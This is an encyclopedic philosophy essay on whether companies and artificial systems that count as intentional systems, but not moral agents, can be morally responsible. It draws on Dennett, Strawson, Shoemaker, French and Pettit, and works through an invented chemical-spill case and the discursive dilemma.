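# Moral responsibility of intentional systems that are not agents

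## The question and the kinds of responsibility it concerns

Someone is morally responsible for what they have done if they can fittingly be praised or blamed for it. Philosophers usually reserve moral responsibility for moral agents, which can understand moral reasons and control their conduct accordingly. The standard example is an ordinary adult human. Companies, public bodies and computer programs are harder to classify. They are intentional systems in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's sense, because an observer can predict much of their behaviour by treating them as if they had beliefs and goals. Most writers on responsibility have assumed that such a system could not be morally responsible without being a moral agent. A few have questioned this assumption, at first in relation to corporations.

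In an invented case, a paint factory keeps its liquid waste in a tank, which a contractor empties every week. Under the company's rules, the purchasing office may pay only contractors who hold a current licence. The contractor's licence lapses because of a delay at the licensing authority, so a purchasing clerk suspends the collections and notifies the site, as the rules require. The site office reads notices of that type once every ten days. In the meantime the tank fills, and a technician on the night shift follows the checklist for a full tank, which ends with opening a valve into the storm drain. The checklist was written years ago, when the tank held only rinse water. The tank now holds solvent, but under the company's division of labour nobody who knew that had any reason to look at the checklist. By the weekend the solvent has reached the river and the wells of a village downstream.

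Suppose each of these people did what a careful person in the same job would have done. The villagers will still not see the poisoning as a natural disaster, like a landslide. A company with its own rules, run for its own profit, did this to them, and they want to know who or what is responsible.

Real cases are seldom as simple as the factory story, because somebody has usually been careless and people can direct their anger at that person. Even then, the anger may hurt the wrong people. In *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, the philosopher David Shoemaker (2019) recalls that after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, people furious with BP boycotted BP petrol stations in America. BP had sold the stations years before, so the boycott mostly hurt small independent owners. Shoemaker reserves the term "pure case" for a wrong committed by a company that is an agent in its own right, when no individual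 member endorsed the wrong and no member deserves blame for it. The factory story leaves open whether the company is an agent, because that is one of the things in dispute.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Part of the villagers' question disappears once we distinguish the senses of "responsibility". Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and distinguish causal responsibility, role responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility.

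To be causally responsible for something is just to be a cause of it. A faulty gasket, for example, can be responsible for a breakdown in this sense (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Responsibility*). Porter and colleagues use a broad test, on which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. By that test the lapsed licence, the ten-day reading cycle, the old checklist and the turn of the valve are all causes of the poisoning, since without any one of them the rest would not have been enough. The technician and the licensing authority are both causes too. The test does not rank these causes or identify anyone to blame.

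Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that go with a post. It mostly concerns what people should do in the future, as when a doctor has to prescribe the right drug and the patient has to take it. People often mean this by "moral responsibilities", for example when they say that a rich country has a moral responsibility to help a poor one. In the factory, the clerk and the technician both had such duties and fulfilled them. Porter and colleagues insist that holding a role is not enough to make a person blameworthy when things go wrong. They call it scapegoating to blame someone only because of their role.

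Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems can have tasks but not moral duties, because only moral agents have moral duties. They also hold that nobody can deserve moral sanction without having failed in a duty. Anyone who wants to blame something that is not a moral agent therefore has to explain how it could have had a duty, or deny that blame depends on failing in one.

Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to an order for compensation. Criminal offences normally combine a forbidden act with a mental element such as intention, recklessness or knowledge, but strict-liability offences, often found in regulatory law, omit the mental element. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that an employee commits. A court could therefore make the paint company pay without deciding whether companies have minds. BP pleaded guilty to several counts of manslaughter and agreed to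 $4.5 billion in fines, and by Shoemaker's account its criminal and civil payments came to more than $42 billion. He sets legal liability aside as a different subject, since someone can accept that BP should pay and still doubt that it makes sense to resent BP.

The remaining kind is moral responsibility. Porter and colleagues define it as the relation between an actor and an occurrence that makes it appropriate to ask the actor why and, depending on the answer, to respond with attitudes like resentment or gratitude and with blame or praise. They take causal responsibility to be necessary for moral responsibility but far from sufficient.

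### Attributability, answerability, accountability

There may be more than one kind of moral responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* traces the modern discussion to an exchange between Susan Wolf and Gary Watson. Wolf objected to theories on which a person is responsible for whatever comes from her own values, because a brutal childhood can produce those values. Watson replied by distinguishing two questions. The first is whether an act is attributable to a person, meaning that it shows what she stands for. The second is whether others may hold her accountable for it, meaning that they may make demands on her and treat her worse for failing to meet them. Questions of fairness arise with accountability. A man whose upbringing made decency overwhelmingly hard may be truly cruel, and it may still be unfair to make him suffer for it.

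Shoemaker added answerability in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), and his later work gives each notion its own capacity and its own emotions:

- An act is attributable to an agent when it expresses the agent's character, which consists of what the agent cares about or is committed to. The fitting responses are admiration and disdain.
- An agent is answerable when it can weigh reasons, so that the question "Why did you do that?" has an answer at least in principle. Approval and disapproval fit here, as do pride and regret in the agent's own case.
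- An agent is accountable when it can show or withhold regard for others, which for Shoemaker involves seeing and feeling their interests from their side. Gratitude and anger are the fitting responses.

Shoemaker thinks the three kinds of responsibility are fully independent. On his account, psychopaths may be neither answerable nor accountable, yet their cruelty is their own and merits disdain. Some people with clinical depression, by contrast, have full regard for others, but what they do fails to express what they care about. If he is right, "Is the paint company morally responsible?" is three questions: whether the spill expresses commitments that run through the company's policies, whether the company has reasons of its own that someone could demand, and whether anger at the company is fitting. Shoemaker answers yes to the second, which concerns answerability, and, as companies now are,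 no to the third, which concerns accountability.

T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith and others whom critics call "attributionists" reject this division. They hold that an agent can be held accountable for any act that reflects the agent's evaluative judgments, even if the agent could not have come to see that the act was wrong. The dispute is about human beings, but it has consequences for companies. Someone who showed that a company makes evaluative judgments would have shown most of what attributionists require before others may blame it, but would still have to show that it meets the hardest of Shoemaker's requirements.

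Philosophers usually require both control and knowledge before an act counts against someone. The agent must have acted voluntarily and without serious duress, and must have foreseen the outcome or been in a position where it could and should have foreseen it. Aristotle excused people who were coerced or forced by circumstance. Many philosophers also give weight to intention, since people choose their intentions in a way that they do not choose results, though people can be blamed for negligence without having intended harm. The factory technician controlled the valve but could not have known what was in the tank, while the people who knew about the solvent had no control over the valve.

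### Resentment, indignation and guilt

Much of the current debate goes back to P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). Strawson started from how much people care about the attitudes behind what others do to them. Someone bruised by another person has reason for resentment if the other acted from contempt, but not if the other merely stumbled. He called responses such as resentment reactive attitudes. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, a commentary on the essay, sorts them by whose will is in question and toward whom: resentment responds to ill will toward oneself, indignation to ill will toward others, and guilt to one's own ill will. In Strawson's view, these attitudes involve a demand for due regard, and holding people responsible is largely a matter of being prone to them. He also described two ways in which the attitudes can lapse, which Watson later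 named excuses and exemptions. An excuse, such as "I couldn't have known", shows that the act did not flout the demand, but the person remains subject to it. An exemption means that no one can sensibly make the demand of that person. Strawson's examples were young children and people with severe mental illness. Others take what he called the objective attitude toward them, managing, treating or training them rather than resenting them.

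In the factory case, all the employees have excuses, and the company looks exempt if it is not a moral agent. Then there is nobody left to resent, although a village has lost its water through the normal working of an organisation that exists to make money. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible, but no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

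### The argument and two ways out of it

The reasoning that exempts the company is short.

1. Only moral agents can be morally responsible.
2. The company is not a moral agent.
3. Therefore the company is not morally responsible.

The opening premise is the agency requirement. It has more behind it than habit. One defence, due to Watson, is that blame is a form of communication: it makes a moral demand, and there is little point in addressing a demand to something that cannot understand it. Another appeals to fairness. Wolf imagined JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, brought up to be just like his father. JoJo does what he wants and wants to be the person he is, but he cannot see that torture is wrong, and Wolf concluded that it may be unfair to hold him responsible. If JoJo is off the hook, with his human mind and his very definite aims, a paint company seems a poor candidate. (Attributionists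 reply that JoJo is on the hook.)

Both defences are about accountability, since they concern demands and the harm that blame does to its target. Neither directly shows that a wrong cannot be attributable to something that is not a moral agent, in the sense of reflecting badly on what that thing is set up to pursue. Premises about accountability support only conclusions about accountability, so it is worth checking that anyone who uses the argument means the same thing by "responsible" in the premises and the conclusion.

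The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Some philosophers accept the conclusion. The individualists described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* hold that only individual human beings can be morally responsible. They would tell the villagers to look harder for a person at fault, or that no one is at fault.

The more popular way to resist is to hold that the company is an agent. Peter French held this view, and so does Pettit. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit argues that corporations are "conversable" agents, able to take in reasons and answer for their commitments, and so are fit to bear responsibility. This response keeps the ordinary notion of responsibility and depends entirely on a claim about what companies are like.

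The other way is to deny the agency requirement. In *Corporations and Non‐Agential Moral Responsibility* (2013), James Dempsey argues that both sides of the corporate debate were wrong to assume it. Anyone who takes this view must instead find another criterion that separates the paint company from the gasket, or from the river that carried the solvent. Without one, non-agential responsibility, meaning moral responsibility that belongs to something other than a moral agent, would be hard to tell from causal responsibility accompanied by indignation.

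### From companies to artificial systems

The word "responsibility" entered the European languages only toward the end of the eighteenth century, in debates about making governments responsible to the people, so applying it to institutions is not new. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the preoccupation with individual free will dates mainly from the twentieth century. This history suggests that the individual person need not be the only natural starting point for thinking about responsibility, though it does not show that an institution can deserve blame.

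The same argument now comes up for artificial systems with designated aims, which are goals given to them by the people who design or deploy them. Suppose the paint company uses a program to manage its waste, with the designated aim of keeping the plant running at the lowest disposal cost, and the program opens the valve. The developers did not foresee this, and the operator on duty had no time to step in. Porter and colleagues describe responsibility gaps as cases like this, in which the system is exempt because it is not a moral agent, and the people around it have excuses because they lacked control or knowledge. They reported in 2023 that the standard view in the literature denied moral agency to AI systems on the grounds that they lack sentience, consciousness, understanding, or reasons of their own. Most of those who allowed for artificial moral agents still did not call them morally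 responsible.

Unlike the program, the company has members who are moral agents, who can read a letter from the village and be ashamed. Porter and colleagues rely on this difference. They point out that one cannot rule out AI systems as moral agents for lacking certain psychological capacities and then relax the standard for institutions, so they treat an institution's moral agency as the combined agency of its individual members. This is consistent, but it helps the villagers very little, because no member of the company did anything wrong.

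## What makes something an intentional system, and what more an agent needs

Someone who knew the paint company's aims could predict much of its behaviour without knowing how it worked inside, and the same is true of its waste program. Nobody predicts a gasket's behaviour this way. Dennett built a theory of belief and desire on this kind of prediction, and one of his favourite examples was a chess program.

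### Three ways to predict a chess program

Suppose you are playing chess against a program and you leave a knight where the program can take it. If it does, it will lose a rook a few moves later. You could predict whether the program will take the knight in three ways, which Dennett (1971) calls stances in *Intentional Systems*.

From the physical stance, you would predict the move by working out the state of every circuit and applying the laws of physics. This would succeed in principle, but Dennett calls it "a pointless and herculean labor". People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, which neither of the other stances can predict, such as when a computer doesn't respond because nobody has plugged it in.

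From the design stance, you predict what the program will do by following its instructions, ignoring the hardware and assuming every part works. People use the same method to predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven, whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

From the intentional stance, you assume the program has the goal of winning and information about the board, and you ask which move would be most rational. You reason that the program can see the trap and wants to keep its rook, so it will leave the knight alone. This prediction may fail if there is no single best move, if you misjudge what information the program has, or if the program has a weakness its designers missed. But it takes a few seconds, and it may be the only prediction an opponent can make.

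An intentional system is anything whose behaviour people can successfully explain and predict from the intentional stance. In 1971 Dennett added that calling a chess program an intentional system does not imply that it really has beliefs. An opponent who preferred to speak of its stored information and goal-specifications would predict the same move. Dennett (1981) went further in *True Believers*, holding that anything "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. He thinks that whether something has a belief is an objective matter, but that only someone who adopts the stance can detect it.

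He also gives rules for adopting it. You credit the system with the beliefs it ought to have in its situation, which are roughly all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available to it. You also credit it with the desires it ought to have, and then predict that it will act on those desires in light of those beliefs.

### Why the thermostat qualifies only trivially

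Many things count as intentional systems under these rules. Dennett's examples include a clam that keeps its shell shut until it is convinced that the danger has passed, varieties of apple tree that are cautious about concluding that it is spring, and a thermostat that turns off the boiler once it believes that the room is warm enough. He even includes lightning, which an electrician once told him always wants the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one.

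In his 1976 essay *Conditions of Personhood*, Dennett grants that a tree may be "a very degenerate, uninteresting, negligible Intentional system". He would still rather count the tree as one than look for a threshold above which it becomes objectively true that something has beliefs.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett considers a thermostat whose switch closes at noon. From the intentional stance, the thermostat noticed that the room had cooled to less than 65 degrees, wanted it back at 65, and believed that closing the switch would warm it. This description fits the thermostat's behaviour, but it adds nothing to the fact that the switch closes whenever the temperature drops below 65. Bennett proposes a "unity condition" to exclude such cases. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells. Saying that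 it is looking for food shows what all these movements have in common, which an account of its physiology is unlikely to do. A thermostat has a single mechanism that already covers everything it does, so a desire would have nothing left to unify.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List separates the serious cases from the trivial ones in a similar way. He argues that if we can't explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think that it really has the property. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields on the same grounds. We can easily explain a thermostat's behaviour without ascribing desires to it, but List thinks that social scientists can't explain the behaviour of firms and states without ascribing aims to them.

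The paint company would also meet Bennett's condition. It might cut its disposal costs by changing contractors, moving a plant or lobbying for a looser rule, and these actions have little in common except their aim.

The spill is harder to explain from the intentional stance. Some employees knew that the tank held solvent, and this bore directly on the company's interests, so by Dennett's rule we should attribute that belief to the company. But nobody would have predicted from that belief that the company would open the valve. An investigator would have to fall back on the design stance and look at the old checklist and the ten-day reading cycle. For this sort of reason, *Explaining Collective Agency*, a defence of what its title calls "internalist corporate interpretivism", objects to treating an organisation as a black box. It takes the beliefs and intentions of the members involved in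 an organisation's internal processes as the main evidence for what the organisation believes. An interpreter who examined those processes at the paint factory might well conclude that the company never believed there was solvent in the tank, although some of its employees did.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Dennett never thought that being an intentional system was enough for responsibility. In *Conditions of Personhood* he ranks intentional systems by order. A first-order system has beliefs and desires about the world, but none about beliefs and desires. A second-order system also has beliefs and desires about its own or someone else's beliefs and desires.

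It is hard to tell whether an animal is a second-order system. Dennett follows the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's advice to ascribe no more mind to an animal than its behaviour requires. A dog that begs for supper wants supper and believes that begging will bring it. We needn't add that it wants its master to believe that it is hungry, since it may beg without thinking of its master as having beliefs at all. Deception seems to be better evidence, but it may also have a simpler explanation. A correspondent told Dennett about a dog that wanted the chair he was sitting in. It scratched at the front door as if to go out, and when he got up to open the door, it ran back and took the chair. The dog may have wanted him to have a false belief, but Dennett points out that it may just have learned that scratching makes its master walk to the door.

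His other example is a bird that lures a predator away from its nest by pretending to have a broken wing. The bird hasn't trained the predator to respond, so we can't explain away the pretence as we did the dog's trick. To make sense of it, we have to mention a desire for the predator to believe something false. But the behaviour is instinctive, and Dennett says that neither the bird nor evolution needs to have had the thought. For purposes of prediction, he counts the bird as much a second-order system as any human being. So when Dennett assigns a system an order, he identifies which ascriptions explain its behaviour and leaves open whether anything inside it has the content we ascribe.

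Language needs one more order of intentionality, according to Paul Grice's theory of meaning, which Dennett adopts. To mean something by an utterance, I must intend my hearer to recognise what I intend. Dennett imagines that his daughter has broken some china and that he leaves it out for his wife to see. He wants her to form a belief, but he hasn't told her anything, because his plan works even if she never realises that he left the china there for her to find.

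Dennett then connects this to responsibility, drawing on Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) for the view that I am responsible for an action only if I was aware of it under the description in question. Otherwise I can't say what I was doing or why, and there is no special reason to ask me. Being able to answer matters because only someone who takes part in giving reasons can be argued into or out of a course of action, and Dennett thinks a person who cannot listen to reason in some matter is not responsible for it. In the factory example, the technician was aware of opening a valve but not of poisoning a river. In a footnote, Dennett allows that people are also responsible for things they should have noticed, but he derives this from their responsibility for actions they were aware of.

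Dennett adds a condition from Harry Frankfurt, who held that a person must be able to want some desires rather than others to move them to act. Frankfurt called a creature that has desires but no such preferences among them a "wanton", and he thought all nonhuman animals and small children were wantons. Dennett argues that changing one's own desires means treating oneself as one would treat another person, by asking for reasons and offering arguments, and that this takes real self-consciousness.

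Dennett regards these conditions as necessary but refuses to call them sufficient, because he thinks "person" names an ideal that actual people only approximate and any cutoff would be arbitrary. He concludes that our confidence that we are dealing with a person is weakest when we want to blame someone, because evidence that they did wrong knowingly and freely is also evidence that they fell short of the ideal.

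### Deep Blue and HAL

Dennett's *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997) applies the idea to HAL, the ship's computer that kills most of the crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The MIT Press Reader reprinted the essay in 2020 as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* It opens with 1981 newspaper reports that a malfunctioning robotic arm at a Kawasaki plant in Japan had killed a repairman by pushing him into a milling machine. For this to have been murder, the arm would have needed *mens rea*, the guilty mind that criminal law requires.

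Dennett compares HAL with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. He thinks Deep Blue deserved the credit for that game. Its designers did not find the winning moves, so he does not credit them with beating Kasparov, just as he would not credit Kasparov's teachers with beating Deep Blue. Within chess, Deep Blue's rudimentary beliefs and desires came close to what the law requires for a guilty mind. But it could not do anything culpable, because it had no way even to consider cheating.

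A human grandmaster might deliberately lose a game to save someone's life, and we might blame one who refused. Dennett argues that to face such a choice, a machine would need to know far more about the world and to monitor itself, with beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. He calls this higher-order intentionality "a necessary precondition for moral responsibility". Deep Blue avoided searching the same line of play twice, which is a kind of self-monitoring, but its designers had built in that policy and it could not examine or revise it. HAL, as the film presents him, can examine or revise his own policies. He notices that he has never met a situation like this one before, and he reports a suspicion that he can't get rid of. After finding that HAL meets the precondition, Dennett considers the excuses that a human defendant might offer, such as insanity and duress.

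Dennett counts a wide range of things as intentional systems, but he offers no support for holding such a system responsible if it isn't a moral agent.

### The robot that picks up bottles

Pettit's definition of an agent requires much less. He imagines a robot six inches high, with eyes on stalks, wheels and two small arms, on a table with half a dozen bottles. Whenever a bottle is lying on its side, the robot rolls up to it and sets it upright. When all the bottles are standing, the robot does nothing. It fails if the lights are off, a photograph of a fallen bottle can fool it, and it may knock a bottle off the table if the bottle is lying too close to the edge.

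For Pettit, this is enough to make the robot an agent. Its purpose is for the bottles to stand upright. It forms representations of its surroundings that are reliable in normal conditions, and it acts on them reliably to achieve its purpose. Even its mistake with the photograph supports this, since only something that represents bottles can misrepresent one. List, who developed the account with Pettit, gives almost the same conditions and treats Dennett's stance as a test of whether something meets them.

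On this account, nearly every intentional system is at least a minimal agent. Dogs and birds are agents, and Pettit argues that companies are too. The exceptions are the simplest systems that Dennett counts as intentional, such as trees, which Pettit thinks are clearly not agents.

Computer scientists use the word "agent" freely. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (Spiegel 2024) describes a technical sense in which an agent is something that turns what it perceives into actions, and its goals come from outside. Spiegel writes that philosophers usually expect an agent to have its own goals and to have deliberated about them.

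### What fuller accounts of agency add

Accounts of the causal side of this richer notion usually start from the work of Donald Davidson, who held that an agent's reasons must be among the causes of an action. If the purchasing clerk had disliked the waste contractor for years, he would have had two reasons to suspend the collections, the company's rule and his grudge, and an observer could have predicted the suspension from either. For Davidson, the clerk counts as acting on the rule because that reason caused him to suspend the collections.

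In *Group Agency, Constitutivism and Responsibility*, Altner (2022) summarises Davidson's model as the claim that a person acts when a desire and a belief together cause the behaviour in the characteristic way. Altner thinks this describes motivated activity well enough but leaves out the will, which is what people care about when they hold one another responsible. Michael Bratman's theory supplies some of what is missing by treating intentions as parts of plans. Once I have decided to travel on Tuesday, I stop weighing up the alternatives, buy a ticket and turn down whatever clashes with the trip. An intention of this kind can guide what I do over days or weeks, which a momentary desire cannot.

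Anscombe differs from Davidson on causes. She doubted that an intention was an inner event that sets the body moving, and she identified intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. The agent can normally answer that question without observing herself. But her account, like Davidson's and Bratman's, concerns the agent's own relation to what she is doing, and successfully predicting a system's behavior from outside doesn't establish that the system has that relation to what it does.

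Dennett can explain the behaviour of the bird with the supposedly broken wing by attributing to it a desire to deceive. On a causal account, however, the bird acted on that desire only if something inside it with that content moved the wing, and Dennett says the bird need not contain any such thing.

Some writers also require that an agent care about its goals. The essay *Desire homuncularism* mentions AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a system that intuitively has no stake in whether it wins.

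A full agent is a system whose own states of mind cause its actions, and it can act for reasons it recognises as reasons. A moral agent can also understand moral reasons and use them to control its conduct.

### Original and as-if intentionality

The phrase "its own states of mind" raises an older dispute about intentionality. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) define intentionality as aboutness, which a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg lacks. John Searle distinguished the original intentionality that a person's thoughts have in their own right from the kind a shopping list has only because people use its marks to stand for groceries. He used the term "as-if intentionality" for cases where there is no aboutness, only a manner of speaking, as when someone says that water wants to run downhill.

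Searle's best-known argument is the Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written instructions for matching Chinese symbols with others. The instructions are so good that people outside take his replies for those of a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand them. A computer running a program does what the man does, so Searle concluded that running the program can't be enough for understanding. If he is right, the chess program's desire to keep its rook is a useful fiction. The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez has said much the same about companies.

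Dennett denied that any deeper fact separates real believers from things we merely treat as believers. In the 1976 essay he considered possible tests, such as whether a believer can put its beliefs into words or is conscious of having them. But people have many beliefs they can't put into words and many they aren't aware of, so these tests would exclude much of what we ordinarily count as human belief. He later argued from evolution that if a robot's aims are second-hand because engineers designed it to have them, then ours are too, since natural selection designed us.

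*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) finds four claims in Dennett's essay "The Myth of Original Intentionality" and argues that he establishes none of them for the contents of thoughts. One of the four, that human beings have only derived intentionality, is hard to reconcile with another, that there is no distinction between original and derived intentionality.

The argument from evolution also conflates two kinds of dependence. My ability to think about icebergs may exist because of natural selection. It doesn't follow that my thought, like the words on a shopping list, is about something only because someone interprets it that way. Dennett can reply that every test he has seen for being about something without anyone's interpretation excludes ordinary human beliefs, and his opponents have yet to offer a better one. But there could be a difference even if nobody has a good test for it.

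### Five cases

With the senses fixed, most of the answers are easy to give.

| | Intentional system | Minimal agent | Full agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Trivially | Disputed | No | No |
| Bottle robot | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dog | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Company | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Human adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Normally |

The thermostat registers the temperature and acts on it reliably, so on a literal reading it meets Pettit's conditions, though it has no more claim to be an agent than the trees he leaves out. A dog's perceptions and wants very plausibly cause its behaviour, but it is doubtful that the dog recognises anything as a reason. Three of the company's four cells are disputed. Some economists and lawyers regard a firm as a web of contracts and deny that it is an agent in even the minimal sense. Others accept that it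 is a minimal agent but disagree about whether its aims and judgments are its own or only its members'.

### Is the disagreement only about words?

Some of the disagreement over what counts as an agent is verbal. Pettit calls the bottle robot an agent, and a philosopher who reserves the word for things that deliberate will not, but the two need not disagree about anything the robot does or could do. That philosopher could describe the robot as "an intentional system that is not an agent", which is close to a contradiction in Pettit's vocabulary. Dempsey's phrase "non-agential moral responsibility" therefore depends on a demanding sense of "agent". The company it was meant to describe is an agent in Pettit's sense, so the phrase would not apply to it.

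Whether the agency requirement is true by definition depends on what "moral agent" means. Brey (2014) reports that the term has traditionally referred to beings that can be held morally responsible for their actions. In that sense, it is true by definition that only moral agents can be morally responsible, and we can learn nothing about companies from the requirement. Brey adds that such beings know right from wrong and can choose freely on the basis of their considered moral judgments. If "moral agent" instead means a being with those capacities, the requirement could be false, and a defender has to explain why they are necessary for responsibility.

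Two people could also disagree about whether the paint company is responsible no matter how they use the word "agent". Suppose they agree on every fact about its conduct, including that it has kept the same aims through several changes of staff and that it adapts when something gets in its way. They also agree, for the sake of argument, that only its employees have thoughts and feelings. One says that the company is to blame for the wells. The other says that it can't be, because there is nobody to blame apart from the employees, who did nothing wrong. They disagree about whether a thing without states of mind of its own can be responsible. A follower of Dennett would distrust the phrase "of its own" and ask instead whether the company can take in a reason and change course because of it. Pettit thinks that companies can do this, and if he is right, the company may be responsible without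 any exception to the agency requirement.

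## Whether corporations are moral agents

For about thirty years, philosophers debating whether companies could be morally responsible mostly accepted the agency requirement, listed what a moral agent needs, and argued about whether companies have it.

### French's decision structure

Peter French started this debate with "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979). He held that a subject is morally responsible for an event if it caused the event and either intended it or intentionally did something that directly caused it. Companies obviously cause events, but French still had to identify an intention that belongs to the company itself.

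He found it in what he called the corporate internal decision structure. This consists of a chart of the company's posts, showing who reports to whom and who decides what, together with the rules that make a decision the company's own. Some of these rules concern procedure and others concern policy. Suppose the paint company is considering whether to move its solvent work to another site:

1. The chart assigns the roles. The site manager reports on costs, the finance office checks the figures and the directors decide.
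2. The procedures combine what these people do. The reports have to reach the directors before the meeting, and a majority vote there settles the question.
3. The policies supply the aims. The company has a policy of cutting its disposal costs, and the directors have to judge the proposal against it.
4. The vote passes and someone signs a lease. The company has now moved its solvent work, and it has done so to cut its disposal costs.

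The directors need not have cared about disposal costs. One may have voted for the move to please the chairman, and another because she lives near the old site. But the decision went through the company's procedure and served its policy, so French would say the company acted for a corporate reason, made up of a corporate desire and a corporate belief.

French's account applies Davidson's model of action to companies, so it also requires that the reason for an action be a cause of it. If the directors would have voted for anything the chairman liked, the company's policy on costs fits the decision but doesn't explain it. The account works better where the policy would have kept any plan that raised costs from reaching the directors.

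French concluded that companies are full moral persons, with whatever rights and duties moral persons normally have. The business ethicist Thomas Donaldson replied that a cat about to pounce on a mouse and a computer alphabetizing names both act intentionally, but neither is a moral person. French's conditions have a related weakness in the spill case. They would make the technician responsible because the technician opened the valve intentionally and the poisoning followed directly, even though the technician could not have known about the solvent.

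Donaldson still thought companies could be morally responsible. He required that a company be able to use moral reasons in its decisions, and that its decision-making control its policies and rules as well as its outward acts. French later gave up the claim about personhood and took a similar position. By the mid-1990s he required that a company be able to consider arguments about its intentions and to change harmful behaviour in response to criticism. The paint company would meet that condition if a letter from the village could lead it to review its old checklists.

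### Pettit's three conditions

Pettit's "Responsibility Incorporated" (2007) has a list of its own, adapted from catechisms in which a serious sin requires grave matter, full knowledge and full consent of the will. On his account, it is appropriate to hold an agent responsible for a choice under these conditions:

- **Value relevance.** The agent is autonomous and faces a choice between doing something good or bad, or right or wrong.
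- **Value judgement.** The agent has the understanding and the access to evidence that it needs to judge how good or bad the options are.
- **Value sensitivity.** The agent has enough control to choose on the basis of those judgements.

Pettit thinks nonhuman animals fail the second condition. A dog can want its dinner but, as far as anyone can tell, it can't consider whether it should want it.

Since Pettit already counts the bottle robot as an agent, he has little trouble counting a company as one. It is harder to show that a company is autonomous, by which he means an agent distinct from its members. The philosopher Anthony Quinton had denied that groups are distinct agents. In his view, to say that the working class is determined to resist a law is just to say that all or most workers are. Pettit concedes that if a company's judgements were only a function of its members' judgements on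 the same points, it might not count as an agent in its own right. He uses a voting example to argue that a company's judgements can't be only a function of its members' judgements in this way.

### A decision that every voter opposed

Pettit imagines a firm that its employees own and run. They have to decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They agree to vote on whether the danger is serious, whether the guard would be effective and whether the loss of pay would be bearable. If a majority says yes to all three questions, the pay sacrifice goes ahead. Three workers stand in for the whole workforce:

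| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Pay sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (3–0) |

Each worker's views are consistent. Each says no to one of the three questions and therefore opposes the sacrifice. But they say no to different questions, so every question gets two yes votes out of three. The chair announces that the sacrifice will go ahead, without knowing that all of them were against it.

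The firm can't consistently take the majority's view on everything. The workers have agreed that the sacrifice (S) is right exactly when the three premises (D, E and B) are all true. A firm that followed every majority would contradict itself by accepting D, E and B but rejecting S. It can avoid the contradiction by accepting all four, which overrules a unanimous vote against S, or by rejecting S and at least one premise, which overrules a two-to-one majority for that premise. Either way, the firm holds at least one view that most of its members reject. It could also suspend judgement, but Pettit assumes that it has to act.

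In practice the questions seldom come up together. A board may settle one in January and another in June, then find in the autumn that those votes commit it to something most of its members reject. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that a better voting rule won't remove the problem. Roughly, no rule that decides each question purely from the members' votes on that question can give every member equal weight and always produce complete and consistent group judgements on a set of connected questions, whatever consistent views the members hold. Franz Dietrich and List later proved a similar result that doesn't require equal weight, only that no single member dictates the outcome.

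Pettit says he will assume that this is enough for autonomy, and much of his argument depends on this assumption. The theorem rules out deriving the group's view on each question from the votes on that question, but not deriving all of the group's views from all of the votes plus a rule the members have agreed on, which is how the firm reached its decision. A follower of Quinton could say that the workers made the sacrifice together, by adopting a rule whose result they didn't foresee. Pettit accepts that the members produce everything the group thinks, and claims only that the resulting set of judgements is most coherent when attributed to the group.

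Who made the decision matters once someone complains about it. In Pettit's story, the spouses of the less well-off workers think the sacrifice is unfair. Each worker can truthfully say that he opposed it, and Pettit allows that perhaps none of them could have foreseen the procedure's result. He concludes that the spouses can blame only the firm. In a real firm, the workers would probably talk to each other, discover that they all opposed the sacrifice and call another vote, and they would bear some of the blame if they didn't.

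Pettit also argues that if only individuals could be responsible, people could incorporate to do something bad and organize it so that none of them was fully to blame. This is a good reason to want corporations to be responsible, but it isn't evidence that they are.

### Whether a company can judge and control what it does

A company forms a judgement when someone puts forward a proposition and the company follows its rules for accepting it. Its members can put forward moral propositions, so Pettit concludes that the company can make moral judgements. John Ladd argued in 1970 that a formal organisation can only work out the means to a goal it already has, and cannot evaluate the goal. Pettit grants that a company's constitution could keep moral questions off the agenda. The company would then have only a remote ability to judge them, since its members would have to change the constitution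 first. But he thinks few companies have such a rule, and that society has no reason to let anyone set up a company with one.

This answers Ladd, but the ability to judge a question is of little use if nobody asks it. Nobody at the paint company asked whether it was safe to empty the tank into the storm drain. It would be hard to accept a plea that the company lacked the evidence, because some of its own staff knew about the solvent.

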